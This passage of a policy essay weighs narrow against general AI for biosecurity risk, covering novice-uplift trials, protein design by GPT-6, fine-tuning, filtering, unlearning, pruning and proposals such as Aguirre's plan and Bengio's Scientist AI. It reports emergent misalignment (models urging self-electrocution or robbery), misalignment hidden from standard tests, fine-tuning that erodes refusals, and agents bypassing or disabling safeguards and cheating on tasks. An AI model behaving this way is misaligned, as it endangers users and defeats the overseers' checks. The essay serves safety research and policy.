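A skilled biologist, by contrast, can already operate the narrow tools and may get more from a good protein-design model than from a chatbot explaining what they learned years ago. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes these two dangers as lowering the barriers to entry and raising the ceiling of harm. Novices far outnumber experts, but an expert is more likely to succeed, so whether narrow or general models are more dangerous depends on which group one expects to attempt an attack.

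The evidence on both sides was weak when Frosst, Hooker and colleagues (2024) reviewed it. They concluded that the language models and biology tools of the time posed no immediate risk, and that much of the research was speculative or used immature methods. Some of the reviewers worked for Cohere, which sells language models.

### What happened when novices used chatbots

The largest public test of whether language models help novices in a real laboratory is a later study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' safety classifiers were off. Over eight weeks in the summer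 of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the work of building a virus, using a virus that does not cause disease. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each person was in.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

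The main result, in the first row, showed no significant difference. The last row did show one, but it excludes people who dropped out, and the dropouts may have differed between the groups. Other results also suggested a modest benefit. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered people or helped them a lot.

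So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. Five people in the internet group finished, so the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Hong and colleagues had expected much higher completion rates and describe the trial as underpowered. It provides fair evidence against a dramatic effect on novices but little evidence against a smaller one.

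Part of the difficulty was getting good answers from the models. They gave useful instructions for growing cells but were often wrong on a DNA analysis task, and an expert would have spotted more of their mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

The trial's models are now old. Participants started with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI models such as o3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. By June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could reproduce published biological AI tools and carry out protein-design work when tested with OpenAI's biological filters off, according to the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. SecureBio ran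 its tests on computers, where AI has tended to do better than in helping novices at a laboratory bench. Even so, the findings make it risky to assume that the trial's 2025 result still holds.

The trial also had no group using narrow systems, so it can't show whether they are safer than general ones. To test that, researchers would need to add a group with only narrow biology tools and another with both kinds of system. If the narrow-tools group did no better than the internet group, that would support the argument about expertise. If the group with both did much better than every other group, the risk would come from combining the systems, and rating each one separately would miss it.

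### When general models design proteins

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code. This weakens the distinction drawn so far between narrow tools, which design molecules, and general-purpose models, which explain and assist. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) gives the results of the laboratory tests, which OpenAI ran with the protein company Onava.

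| What the models designed | Designs tested | Designs that bound to the target | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
| New binding regions for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| Fragments of five antibodies used as medicines | 272 | 179 | 66% |

The task in the first row is the hardest because it required inventing a protein instead of altering one that already worked. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, but specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to send to the laboratory. The results in the other two rows are less surprising, since altering an antibody starts with a structure known to bind.

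NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* found that purpose-built tools still outperformed large foundation models on specific biology tasks. RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper, compared with 10.9% for GPT-6.2, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments. On a computer test of how well designs match a required structure, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. A newer, unreleased OpenAI model scored 43.7% on the same test, against RFdiffusion's 27.8%, so the specialised tools' lead may not last.

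OpenAI's tests were about useful proteins, and binding to a target is a long way from causing harm. They matter here because a user could describe a goal in words to the general-purpose model, which did part of the design while narrow models did the rest. AI agents can also choose and run biology tools for a user, as they did in early RAND tests that the Frontier Model Forum cites.

Restricting access to a narrow tool may only delay a determined user if a general-purpose agent can rebuild the tool from the paper that describes it. The Frontier Model Forum also cites experiments suggesting that safeguards inside a biology tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may bypass them or switch them off. It recommends testing agents and biology tools both together and separately.

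Rules on general-purpose models could reduce some of the risk from narrow ones. A novice who can't operate a biology tool needs an agent to do it, and the agent's developer can refuse the request or watch for a suspicious series of steps. In the EU, developers of models in the systemic-risk tier already have to assess such risks. These rules don't address the risk from a trained biologist who downloads an open-source tool and runs it without an agent. Developers also can't monitor an agent built on open weights once someone runs it on their own computers.

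## What specialising a general model removes

Bengio's remark about a language model that "doesn't know everything about the world" holds only if developers can remove knowledge from a general-purpose model. They can try by fine-tuning the model on one subject, filtering dangerous subjects out of the original training data, training a finished model to forget those subjects, or shrinking the model to the part they need. Fine-tuning is usually the cheapest and removes the least.

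### What fine-tuning leaves behind

Fine-tuning a model on tax law adjusts its weights slightly to make good answers to tax questions more likely. Nothing in this process pushes the model to lose its knowledge of chemistry. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens by quoting Jain and colleagues (2023), who concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" that hides them, and a little further training can bring them back. A tax model made this way might answer only tax questions and still retain most of what the original had learned about viruses.

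Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning changes the same weights and can undo some of that training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) found that even common, harmless datasets could make a model less safe, though less so than harmful ones. At the time, Meta and OpenAI were encouraging companies to customise models, Meta through its open Llama models and OpenAI through its fine-tuning service.

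Newer medical models have the same problem. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests models in three-turn Japanese conversations in which a user tries to get unsafe medical answers. It compares two general-purpose Qwen3 models with medical versions fine-tuned from them. After fine-tuning, the smaller model's safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50, and the larger one's fell more, from 6.40 to 4.85.

Medical fine-tuning doesn't always do this. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant safety benefit overall, but the UltraMedical models became consistently safer than their originals, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. The paper's explanation is that medical fine-tuning rewards a model for answering clinical questions, which may weaken its tendency to refuse. Developers can apparently avoid this loss of safety, but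 only if they deliberately try to.

A fine-tuned specialist model can carry a higher misuse risk than the general-purpose model it came from, because it may keep that model's dangerous knowledge but refuse fewer requests for it.

### When narrow training changes behaviour everywhere

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the assistant didn't warn them about it. After this training, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

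The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known rate, 20% of answers, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, but it is still alarming for a model fine-tuned only on code.

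Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on secure code, and it did not become misaligned. In another control, the users in the training examples said they wanted insecure code for educational purposes, and the original tests found no misalignment either. Flawed code alone therefore didn't seem to cause the misalignment, which appeared to depend on the assistant secretly harming the user in the examples.

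Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result and extended it to other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated bad advice in eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Models fine-tuned on it became broadly misaligned, while models fine-tuned on correct advice did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, which is worrying because a company checking its data is more likely to miss subtle errors.

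The OpenAI team looked for a cause using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into distinct patterns, called features. When they strengthened a feature associated with toxic characters, ordinary GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, and when they weakened it in the misaligned models, the bad behaviour declined. On this account, GPT-4o learned to imitate villains during its original training, and the narrow data made it act like one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents that included stories about villains and domination.

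Other researchers emphasise the intentions that the training data implies, or the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues describe the cause as contested, because each explanation rests on different models and data. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets under the same conditions. Control models trained on correct answers to the same questions in 12 of those datasets showed almost no effect. Some misaligned models misbehaved at similar overall rates but in very different ways, so the overall rate alone can be too little to show what has gone wrong.

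The effect is also less common than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two training runs each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs, and three more did so in one. In those seven runs, the model usually learned to write insecure code before it became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided misalignment in five of them while keeping at least 90% of the new skill.

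Early stopping may not fully solve the problem. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules but found no strong runs that were better aligned at similar or lower training error. This suggests a developer may have to give up some of the narrow training to keep the model safe.

Other remedies can hide the problem instead of removing it. The OpenAI team found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misalignment on its tests. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on insecure code, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original coding data. Mixing good and bad data from the start had a similar result, as the table shows for GPT-4o.

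| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about fish or the sea |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversation | Under 0.4% | 22.3% when asked to answer in a coding format |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful conversation | Under 0.4% | 25.0% when asked to answer in a coding format |

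The recipe model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Even training data with only 5% insecure code caused some misbehaviour when the prompt contained a coding cue.

An accountancy firm that fine-tunes a model on accurate tax advice has little reason to expect broad misalignment, since the control models trained on correct data stayed aligned. When the OpenAI team used human-written data instead of data invented for the experiment, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. The danger is greater for a firm that trains on a large archive of its own code or correspondence without checking it. If the firm then tests the product only on the intended task, it could miss harmful behaviour on other subjects.

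### Leaving knowledge out from the start

Filtering removes text on an unwanted subject from the training data before the model is trained, so the model never learns from it. This method has produced the best evidence that developers can build a model without knowledge of a subject.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, and measured this knowledge with a public test of harmless questions on neighbouring topics. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

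A keyword filter also discards many harmless biology papers. The team therefore built a less strict version that used a small AI classifier to select which suspicious documents to keep. Running this filter took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the test, which did not show the possible answers side by side. They did about as well as an unfiltered model on common sense and on questions about other subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology papers related to the threat. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after training withstood.

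In absolute terms, this is not much protection. The 300 million tokens amount to less than 0.1% of the models' training data, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect obtaining good data to be harder. The public dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make and cover only relatively harmless material.

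In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the tamper resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* and argue that removing information cannot by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn it. *DETER* (2026) tested filtering on medical knowledge in models with up to about a billion parameters. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. When the developers also trained the model against medical text during its original training, it needed about 2.1 million tokens.

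The figures in *DETER* and *Deep Ignorance* are hard to compare because predicting the next word of a medical paper is a different test from answering questions about dangerous biology. Both papers also use models far smaller than the leading ones, so neither can show how long filtering would remain effective in a model people would want to misuse.

Some evidence suggests that filtering works better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical words and phrases from documents instead of deleting whole documents. Their largest model filtered this way, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth when whole documents were removed. The model filtered by words and phrases did little better than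 guessing on two medical exams, and it told one questioner that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". It became slightly worse at biology but stayed about as good at other subjects.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model needs to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, the model trained without the medical phrases refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals on other subjects.

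A more basic limit of filtering is that a model can still use a fact it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well on them when given a research abstract containing each answer. An AI agent with a search engine could find such a passage itself, but a person could find it with the same search engine, which limits how much extra help the agent gives.

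Circuit breaking, which disrupts a trained model's internal activity on chosen subjects, made the models worse at using information in the prompt. It worked well alongside filtering, but none of the defences stopped an attack that combined fine-tuning with text supplied in the prompt.

Filtering is also better at removing knowledge than at changing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of the training documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. It might therefore reduce the misuse risk from biology but do little about agentic risk, because an agent can cheat to finish its task without knowing any virology.

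A model trained without dangerous biology is still general-purpose, since it can write poems, draft contracts and find bugs in software. The EU would treat it as general-purpose, even though it fits Bengio's description of a model that doesn't know everything. Filtering may prevent misuse better than narrowing does, because it removes the dangerous knowledge and keeps the useful subjects. The drug-discovery software that proposed poisons was narrow and still contained the dangerous knowledge.

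### Training a model to forget

Filtering comes too late for a model that already exists. *Unlearning* tries to remove a subject by further training. The developer prepares one set of examples to keep and another to forget, then trains the model to do well on the first and badly on the second. In one common method, the training minimises

L = L_keep − L_forget

where L_keep and L_forget measure the model's error on each set. Suppose both errors start at 2, so that L is 0. If training raises the error on the forbidden subject to 8 and the error on everything else only to 2.1, L falls to −5.9. The method counts that as a large improvement. Other methods push the model toward random answers on the forbidden subject or scramble its internal activity there.

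A model's answers can change completely while most of the knowledge behind them stays in its weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with small language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model that had learned English and Korean to imitate one that had learned only English, until the two gave almost identical outputs, even on Korean text. When they then taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, so it must have kept something useful from its earlier training.

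Lee and colleagues found a way to make unlearning last. They first made a model unlearn a subject, then distilled it into a new network with random weights. The new network picked up the wanted skills but not the ones that unlearning had only hidden. When they tried to teach it the forbidden subject, it sometimes learned about as slowly as a model never trained on that subject.

Training a new network takes a lot of computing power, so the team also tried partly scrambling the old model's weights and repairing the damage by distillation. More scrambling made the forgetting last longer but took more computing. At the strongest setting, the forgetting was as durable as with retraining on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60% to 80% of the computing power. Developers had to label only 0.01% of the training data instead of sorting all of it. The main tests used models with about 100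 million parameters, so the savings may differ for large ones.

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model using more than a third of the original training compute normally becomes its provider. A company that removed a dangerous subject this thoroughly but kept the model general-purpose would therefore probably take on a provider's duties, even though one that fine-tuned the model lightly and removed nothing would not.

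Ordinary unlearning costs much less but is much easier to reverse. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, an attacker needed 13 times fewer tokens to restore medical knowledge after unlearning than after medical phrases had been filtered from the training data. Unlearning may still help if the developer keeps the weights private and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model, but it is weak protection once anyone can download the weights.

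### Shrinking a model to one skill

Besides distilling a large model into a smaller one, a developer can prune it by removing parts of the trained network, such as individual neurons. If the neurons for tax law were separate from those for chemistry, a developer could delete the chemistry neurons. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) examines why such selective deletion is difficult and why a developer might need to start with a broad model.

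Their first experiment used strings of sixteen 0s and 1s. In each of four easy tasks, a network had to determine whether a different group of four digits contained an odd number of 1s. The hard task was to do the same for all 16 digits. A network that can do the easy tasks has a shortcut for the hard one. For example, if the four groups contain 1, 2, 3 and 2 ones, two groups have odd counts, so the total must be even.

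None of the 40 networks trained on the hard task alone learned it within two billion examples. When the training also included the easy tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one, usually within 200 million examples. Broader training made the narrow skill possible because the networks could build it from simpler skills.

If real skills work this way, some strong narrow systems must start as broader ones, and rules that discouraged general-purpose models could make those narrow systems harder to build. But Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a large collection of text. The finding seems more relevant to skills such as legal reasoning, which draw on language and general knowledge, although nobody has shown exactly how much breadth those skills need.

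In another experiment, researchers trained networks on two unrelated families of tasks, then deleted the neurons that mattered least for one family, stopping when further cuts would have ruined performance on that family. A little extra training could often restore some of the other family's skills, because the two families partly shared neurons. The amount restored varied between networks. When the researchers first trained the network with a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights toward zero, the unwanted skills did not come back.

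The team also tried to make a small language model that specialised in Python code by pruning Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and retraining what was left on Python files. This took much less data than training a similar model from scratch or distilling one from a larger Llama model. After enough retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python. The model didn't seem to have a separate Python section that the team could extract.

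Michaud and colleagues showed that pruning is an efficient way to keep a skill, but they did not test what their Python model could still do outside Python. Lee and colleagues measured how well distillation removes a skill. The cheapest way to make a small specialised model may therefore leave more of the general model's other skills in place than a more expensive one, and a developer who only wants to save money has no reason to check.

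Distillation can also pass on bad behaviour. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it generate lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists could become misaligned too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A specialist distilled from a misaligned general model might therefore pick up its bad behaviour along with the skill. The experiment did not use Lee and colleagues' method of unlearning a subject before distillation, so it does not show that their method would fail.

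A newer approach tries to keep skills separate from the beginning. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that stores what a model learns about a chosen subject in a particular set of weights, which the developer can later delete. In tests that included removing biology learned from Wikipedia, the method struck a better balance than data filtering between removing the chosen knowledge and keeping the rest, but it required more computation. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into separate "experts", the sub-networks that some large models switch on and off. If such methods work at scale, a laboratory could train one model and release a version without the hazardous knowledge.

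### Who can afford to remove knowledge, and who could check

The original developer is in the best position to filter dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. Filtering costs little compared with training, but a company that buys or rents the finished model would have to spend as much as the developer did to train it again. It can afford fine-tuning, which the EU's rules also make easiest. A law that steers firms toward adapting existing models could therefore produce many narrow products that keep nearly all of the original model's dangerous knowledge.

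Filtering can also remove material that legitimate users need, such as virology that a vaccine researcher may rely on. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company offering a filtered model through its own service could connect trusted users to a database of the missing material, which the model could use even though it had never learned it. The company would still have to decide whom to trust, and it would have much less control over a model that people run on their own computers.

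A regulator could not confirm that a model had lost a subject just by asking it questions. Lee and colleagues' two language models gave almost the same outputs, but one was much easier to train in Korean. The regulator would also have to fine-tune the model and measure how quickly the knowledge returned. It could require, for example, that a model still score no better than chance on a biology test after training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. It would need a separate test in which the prompt supplies the facts, and even a well-filtered model might fail that one.

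Passing a regulator's tests would show only that the model had resisted the attacks the regulator tried. O'Brien and colleagues say the same of their own tests, and Rosati and colleagues argue that a guarantee would also need limits on how quickly an attack can change the model. Inspecting the training data would help a regulator find documents that a filter had missed, but the public summary the EU requires would not be detailed enough.

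Checking that a model can do only one thing would be harder still. A regulator can write a test for virology, but to confirm that a model can do only tax law, it would need tests for every other task, which it can't write. The EU's exemption for models limited to a narrow set of tasks is easy to apply to a speech-transcription model, which can only turn sound into text. It is much harder to apply to a language model that a developer has fine-tuned or pruned, because that model can still respond on any subject.

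A law could instead regulate models according to how easily someone could make them dangerous. Bengio came closer to this approach in his opening statement to the Canadian committee than in his later remark about specialised models. In the opening statement, recorded in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #108 for Industry, Science and Technology*, he listed being "easily transformable to help bad actors design dangerous cyber-attacks and weapons" among the capabilities that could bring harm. A regulator could test for that without first deciding whether the model was narrow.

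## Proposals for tool AI, and what agents do inside narrow tasks

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model does little to reduce agentic risk. Some researchers have instead proposed limiting what AI systems do. They want developers to build tools, which give people information, and to avoid building agents, which act on information themselves.

### The argument for tools

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with superintelligent AI. His main example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which compares possible routes and displays the best one. The driver then decides whether to take it.

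In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could separate these two steps in nearly all software and so choose the tool version. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, he agreed that agents with artificial general intelligence (AGI, or roughly human-level ability across most tasks) would be dangerous, but thought nobody needed to build them. He expected tools to be "our default picture of how AGI will work", a prediction that *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* revisits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that a safe tool would be hard to build and that developers might not choose to build AGI that way.

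In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) instead pictured general intelligence coming from a large collection of AI services, each performing tasks such as translating documents or designing circuits. Agents would be one product among many, and progress would not depend on them. Drexler did not dismiss the danger from agents. In a later post quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that its importance was "assumed, not debated".

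The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would beat tools both economically and technically. The economic argument is that people are slow. Suppose an AI system takes 90 minutes to do a job and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. Removing the person would save a tenth of the time. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the job and the check together take just under 11 minutes, and removing the person would make the process about twelve times faster. The faster the AI gets, the larger the share of time a company saves by letting it act alone.

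The technical argument is that an agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to consult an outside source. A system that makes these choices well should learn more and give better answers. It can also decline to act when acting would not help, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool.

Branwen also doubted that human checks would keep tools safe. In chess contests that paired people with computers, the people at first chose most of the moves, but as the programs improved, they came to do little more than prepare openings. People who rely on a tool can also lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes. Branwen accepted that regulation might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expected the pressure to adopt them to remain.

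### How the predictions have fared

Karnofsky's picture fitted the first popular chatbots fairly well. GPT-4 answered questions and left people to act on the answers. But companies soon began turning such models into agents, and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) noted that they had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says companies build agents because users want them and companies can profit from them, as Branwen expected.

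The evidence for Branwen's technical argument is more mixed. Language models gained much of their ability by predicting a fixed collection of text, which involves no action in the world. Later models improved when developers trained them to reason at length before answering. On a test of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 56%, while its reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 78% and 88%, according to Aguirre. This supports the idea that a system benefits from choosing how long to think. But a person can still take every action after a model has thought for an hour, so the scores do not show that the best AI systems have to be agents.

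Drexler was right that companies would sell AI as many separate services. Much of the industry built these on broad models that can support dozens of services, whereas many readers had imagined that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. For example, Harvey's legal tools and many medical products run on broad models. A flaw in a shared model can affect every service that runs on it.

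### Aguirre's plan

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, wants governments to counter the pressure toward general agents. His essay is the most detailed proposal here for using rules to push developers toward narrower or more limited systems. He would use *autonomy*, *generality* and *intelligence* to decide how strictly to regulate each system:

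- A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex actions without much human oversight, as a self-driving car can.
- It has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including some that its developer did not train it for, as GPT-4 can.
- It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, as AlphaFold does.

Aguirre thinks the most acute risks come from systems that combine all three. His plan bases its requirements on how many of these properties a system has.

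| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | None | None |
| Strong in one | None | Depends on the risk and use; may need an approved safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on the risk of major harm, and a shutdown switch nobody can remove |
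| Above either compute cap | Banned | Banned |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The ban in the last row would stay in force until countries agreed to raise the caps.

Aguirre would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and a running system at 10^20 FLOP per second, or roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by his figures. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so he would build enforcement into the hardware. For example, a chip could stop working on a large AI system unless a regulator kept renewing its permission. He would start with rules in the United States and then seek an agreement with China and other countries.

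Aguirre's method of counting compute would close a gap in the EU's rules. Suppose a laboratory trains a large model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP and then uses 10^25 FLOP to distil it into a smaller one. The EU would normally count only the 10^25 toward the smaller model's total, while Aguirre would count 9.1 × 10^26. He would also include the original training when counting compute for a fine-tuned model. A specialised model made from a large general one would therefore count as being as large as the original, while a weather model trained from scratch would count as small.

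### How liability would change a developer's choice

Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable for harm caused by systems that are strong in all three properties. They would have to pay even if they had been careful, whereas ordinary American law usually requires a victim to show that the company was at fault. Companies involved in the same system would share responsibility, and executives could face personal penalties for gross negligence.

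A developer could qualify for a *safe harbour* from strict liability, and fall under the ordinary rules instead, by showing that its system was small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre counts a system as narrow only if the developer designed and trained it for a fixed and limited set of tasks, so a general-purpose model behind a tax adviser's website would not qualify.

Liability could influence large developers far more than the EU's paperwork does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a general agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, or $100 million in expected annual damage. If victims could prove fault in one case out of five, the developer would expect to pay $20 million a year under ordinary rules and $100 million under strict liability. The extra $80 million exceeds the $60 million that developer A in the first section gains by staying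 general, so A would switch to a narrow system that qualified for a safe harbour.

But A could instead keep a general-purpose model and make it passive, perhaps by having it answer questions without controlling a computer. If that reduced A's profit by only $20 million, A would choose the passive model. Aguirre's plan therefore discourages developers from combining the three properties, but they may give up a property other than generality.

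### Objections to the plan

Compute is a poor measure of danger, and it becomes a worse one as developers learn to train models more efficiently. If developers became six times as efficient with compute each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, then after two years a model trained at Aguirre's cap would be as capable as one that took 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP at the start. Aguirre accepts that governments may need to lower the cap over time, or replace it with rules based on capability and risk.

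His safe harbour for small models has the same problem. He would set its limit at no more than a tenth of the cap, or 10^26 FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less compute than that to train. Some might therefore escape strict liability, unless the limit were much lower or his broader way of counting compute pushed them above it.

Another objection is that a passive model may not stay passive. Aguirre admits that developers may find it hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to plan only a short way ahead, or to avoid questions about what to do. His definition of a passive system requires it to have little ability to act even after modest modification. A regulator would therefore have to test modified versions, just as it would to check whether a model had really lost its knowledge of virology.

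The definition of "narrow" would also cause disputes. Aguirre gives AlphaFold as an example of a narrow system, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose. Misclassifying a model might cost a company tens of thousands of euros under the EU's basic duties, but it could cost billions under strict liability.

Narrow systems can also be dangerous without acting on their own. Aguirre acknowledges this in a footnote, writing that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. This exception is important because the drug-discovery software that proposed poisons was also narrow and never carried out a plan by itself.

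Liability works badly for the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it owns. A firm worth $50 billion has little financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $100 billion or $1 trillion. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong mechanism for preventing harm on that scale. He sees it as a quick first step, to be followed by injunctions against dangerous projects and by licensing.

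Critics could also object that hardware controls invite surveillance, that rival countries won't cooperate, and that the plan gives up the benefits of AGI. Aguirre replies that the controls would cover only large computing clusters and need not reveal anyone's data or models. He thinks countries could agree out of self-interest, since none could control superintelligence. He admits that some medical advances would take longer, but thinks people can wait until developers know how to build AGI safely. How convincing this argument is depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is and whether an agreement would hold.

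### A general system without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues propose a *Scientist AI* that could answer questions on any subject but would not be an agent. They divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. They argue that removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control. A Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals of its own, and it could do very little except give probabilities.

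The system would have two parts. A world model would generate theories to explain the available evidence, and an inference machine would use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. It would average over all the plausible theories instead of choosing one. Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well, and an action has a 10% chance of causing serious harm under one and no chance under the other. The Scientist AI would put the risk at 5%. If it were checking another AI system's actions against a limit of 1%, it would block this one, while a system that used only the second theory would allow it.

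In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue formally that such a system would be safe. The system's training data would separate facts from claims. If a salesman wrote that a drug was harmless, the data would record that he had said so, and the system would have to estimate whether it was true. Training would reward the system for explaining the data, and never for what happened after people acted on its answers, so it would have no direct incentive to choose answers for their effects on the world.

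The system could still become dangerous by accident, but to cause a disaster it would normally have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. As a simplified example, suppose a disaster required the wrong kind of error on 20 separate questions, each with a one-in-ten chance. If the errors were independent, the chance of making all 20 would be one in 10^20. Real errors would not be independent, and the paper's proof is more complicated. Its conclusion also depends heavily on the assumptions that dangerous predictors are rare and that training does not happen to favour them.

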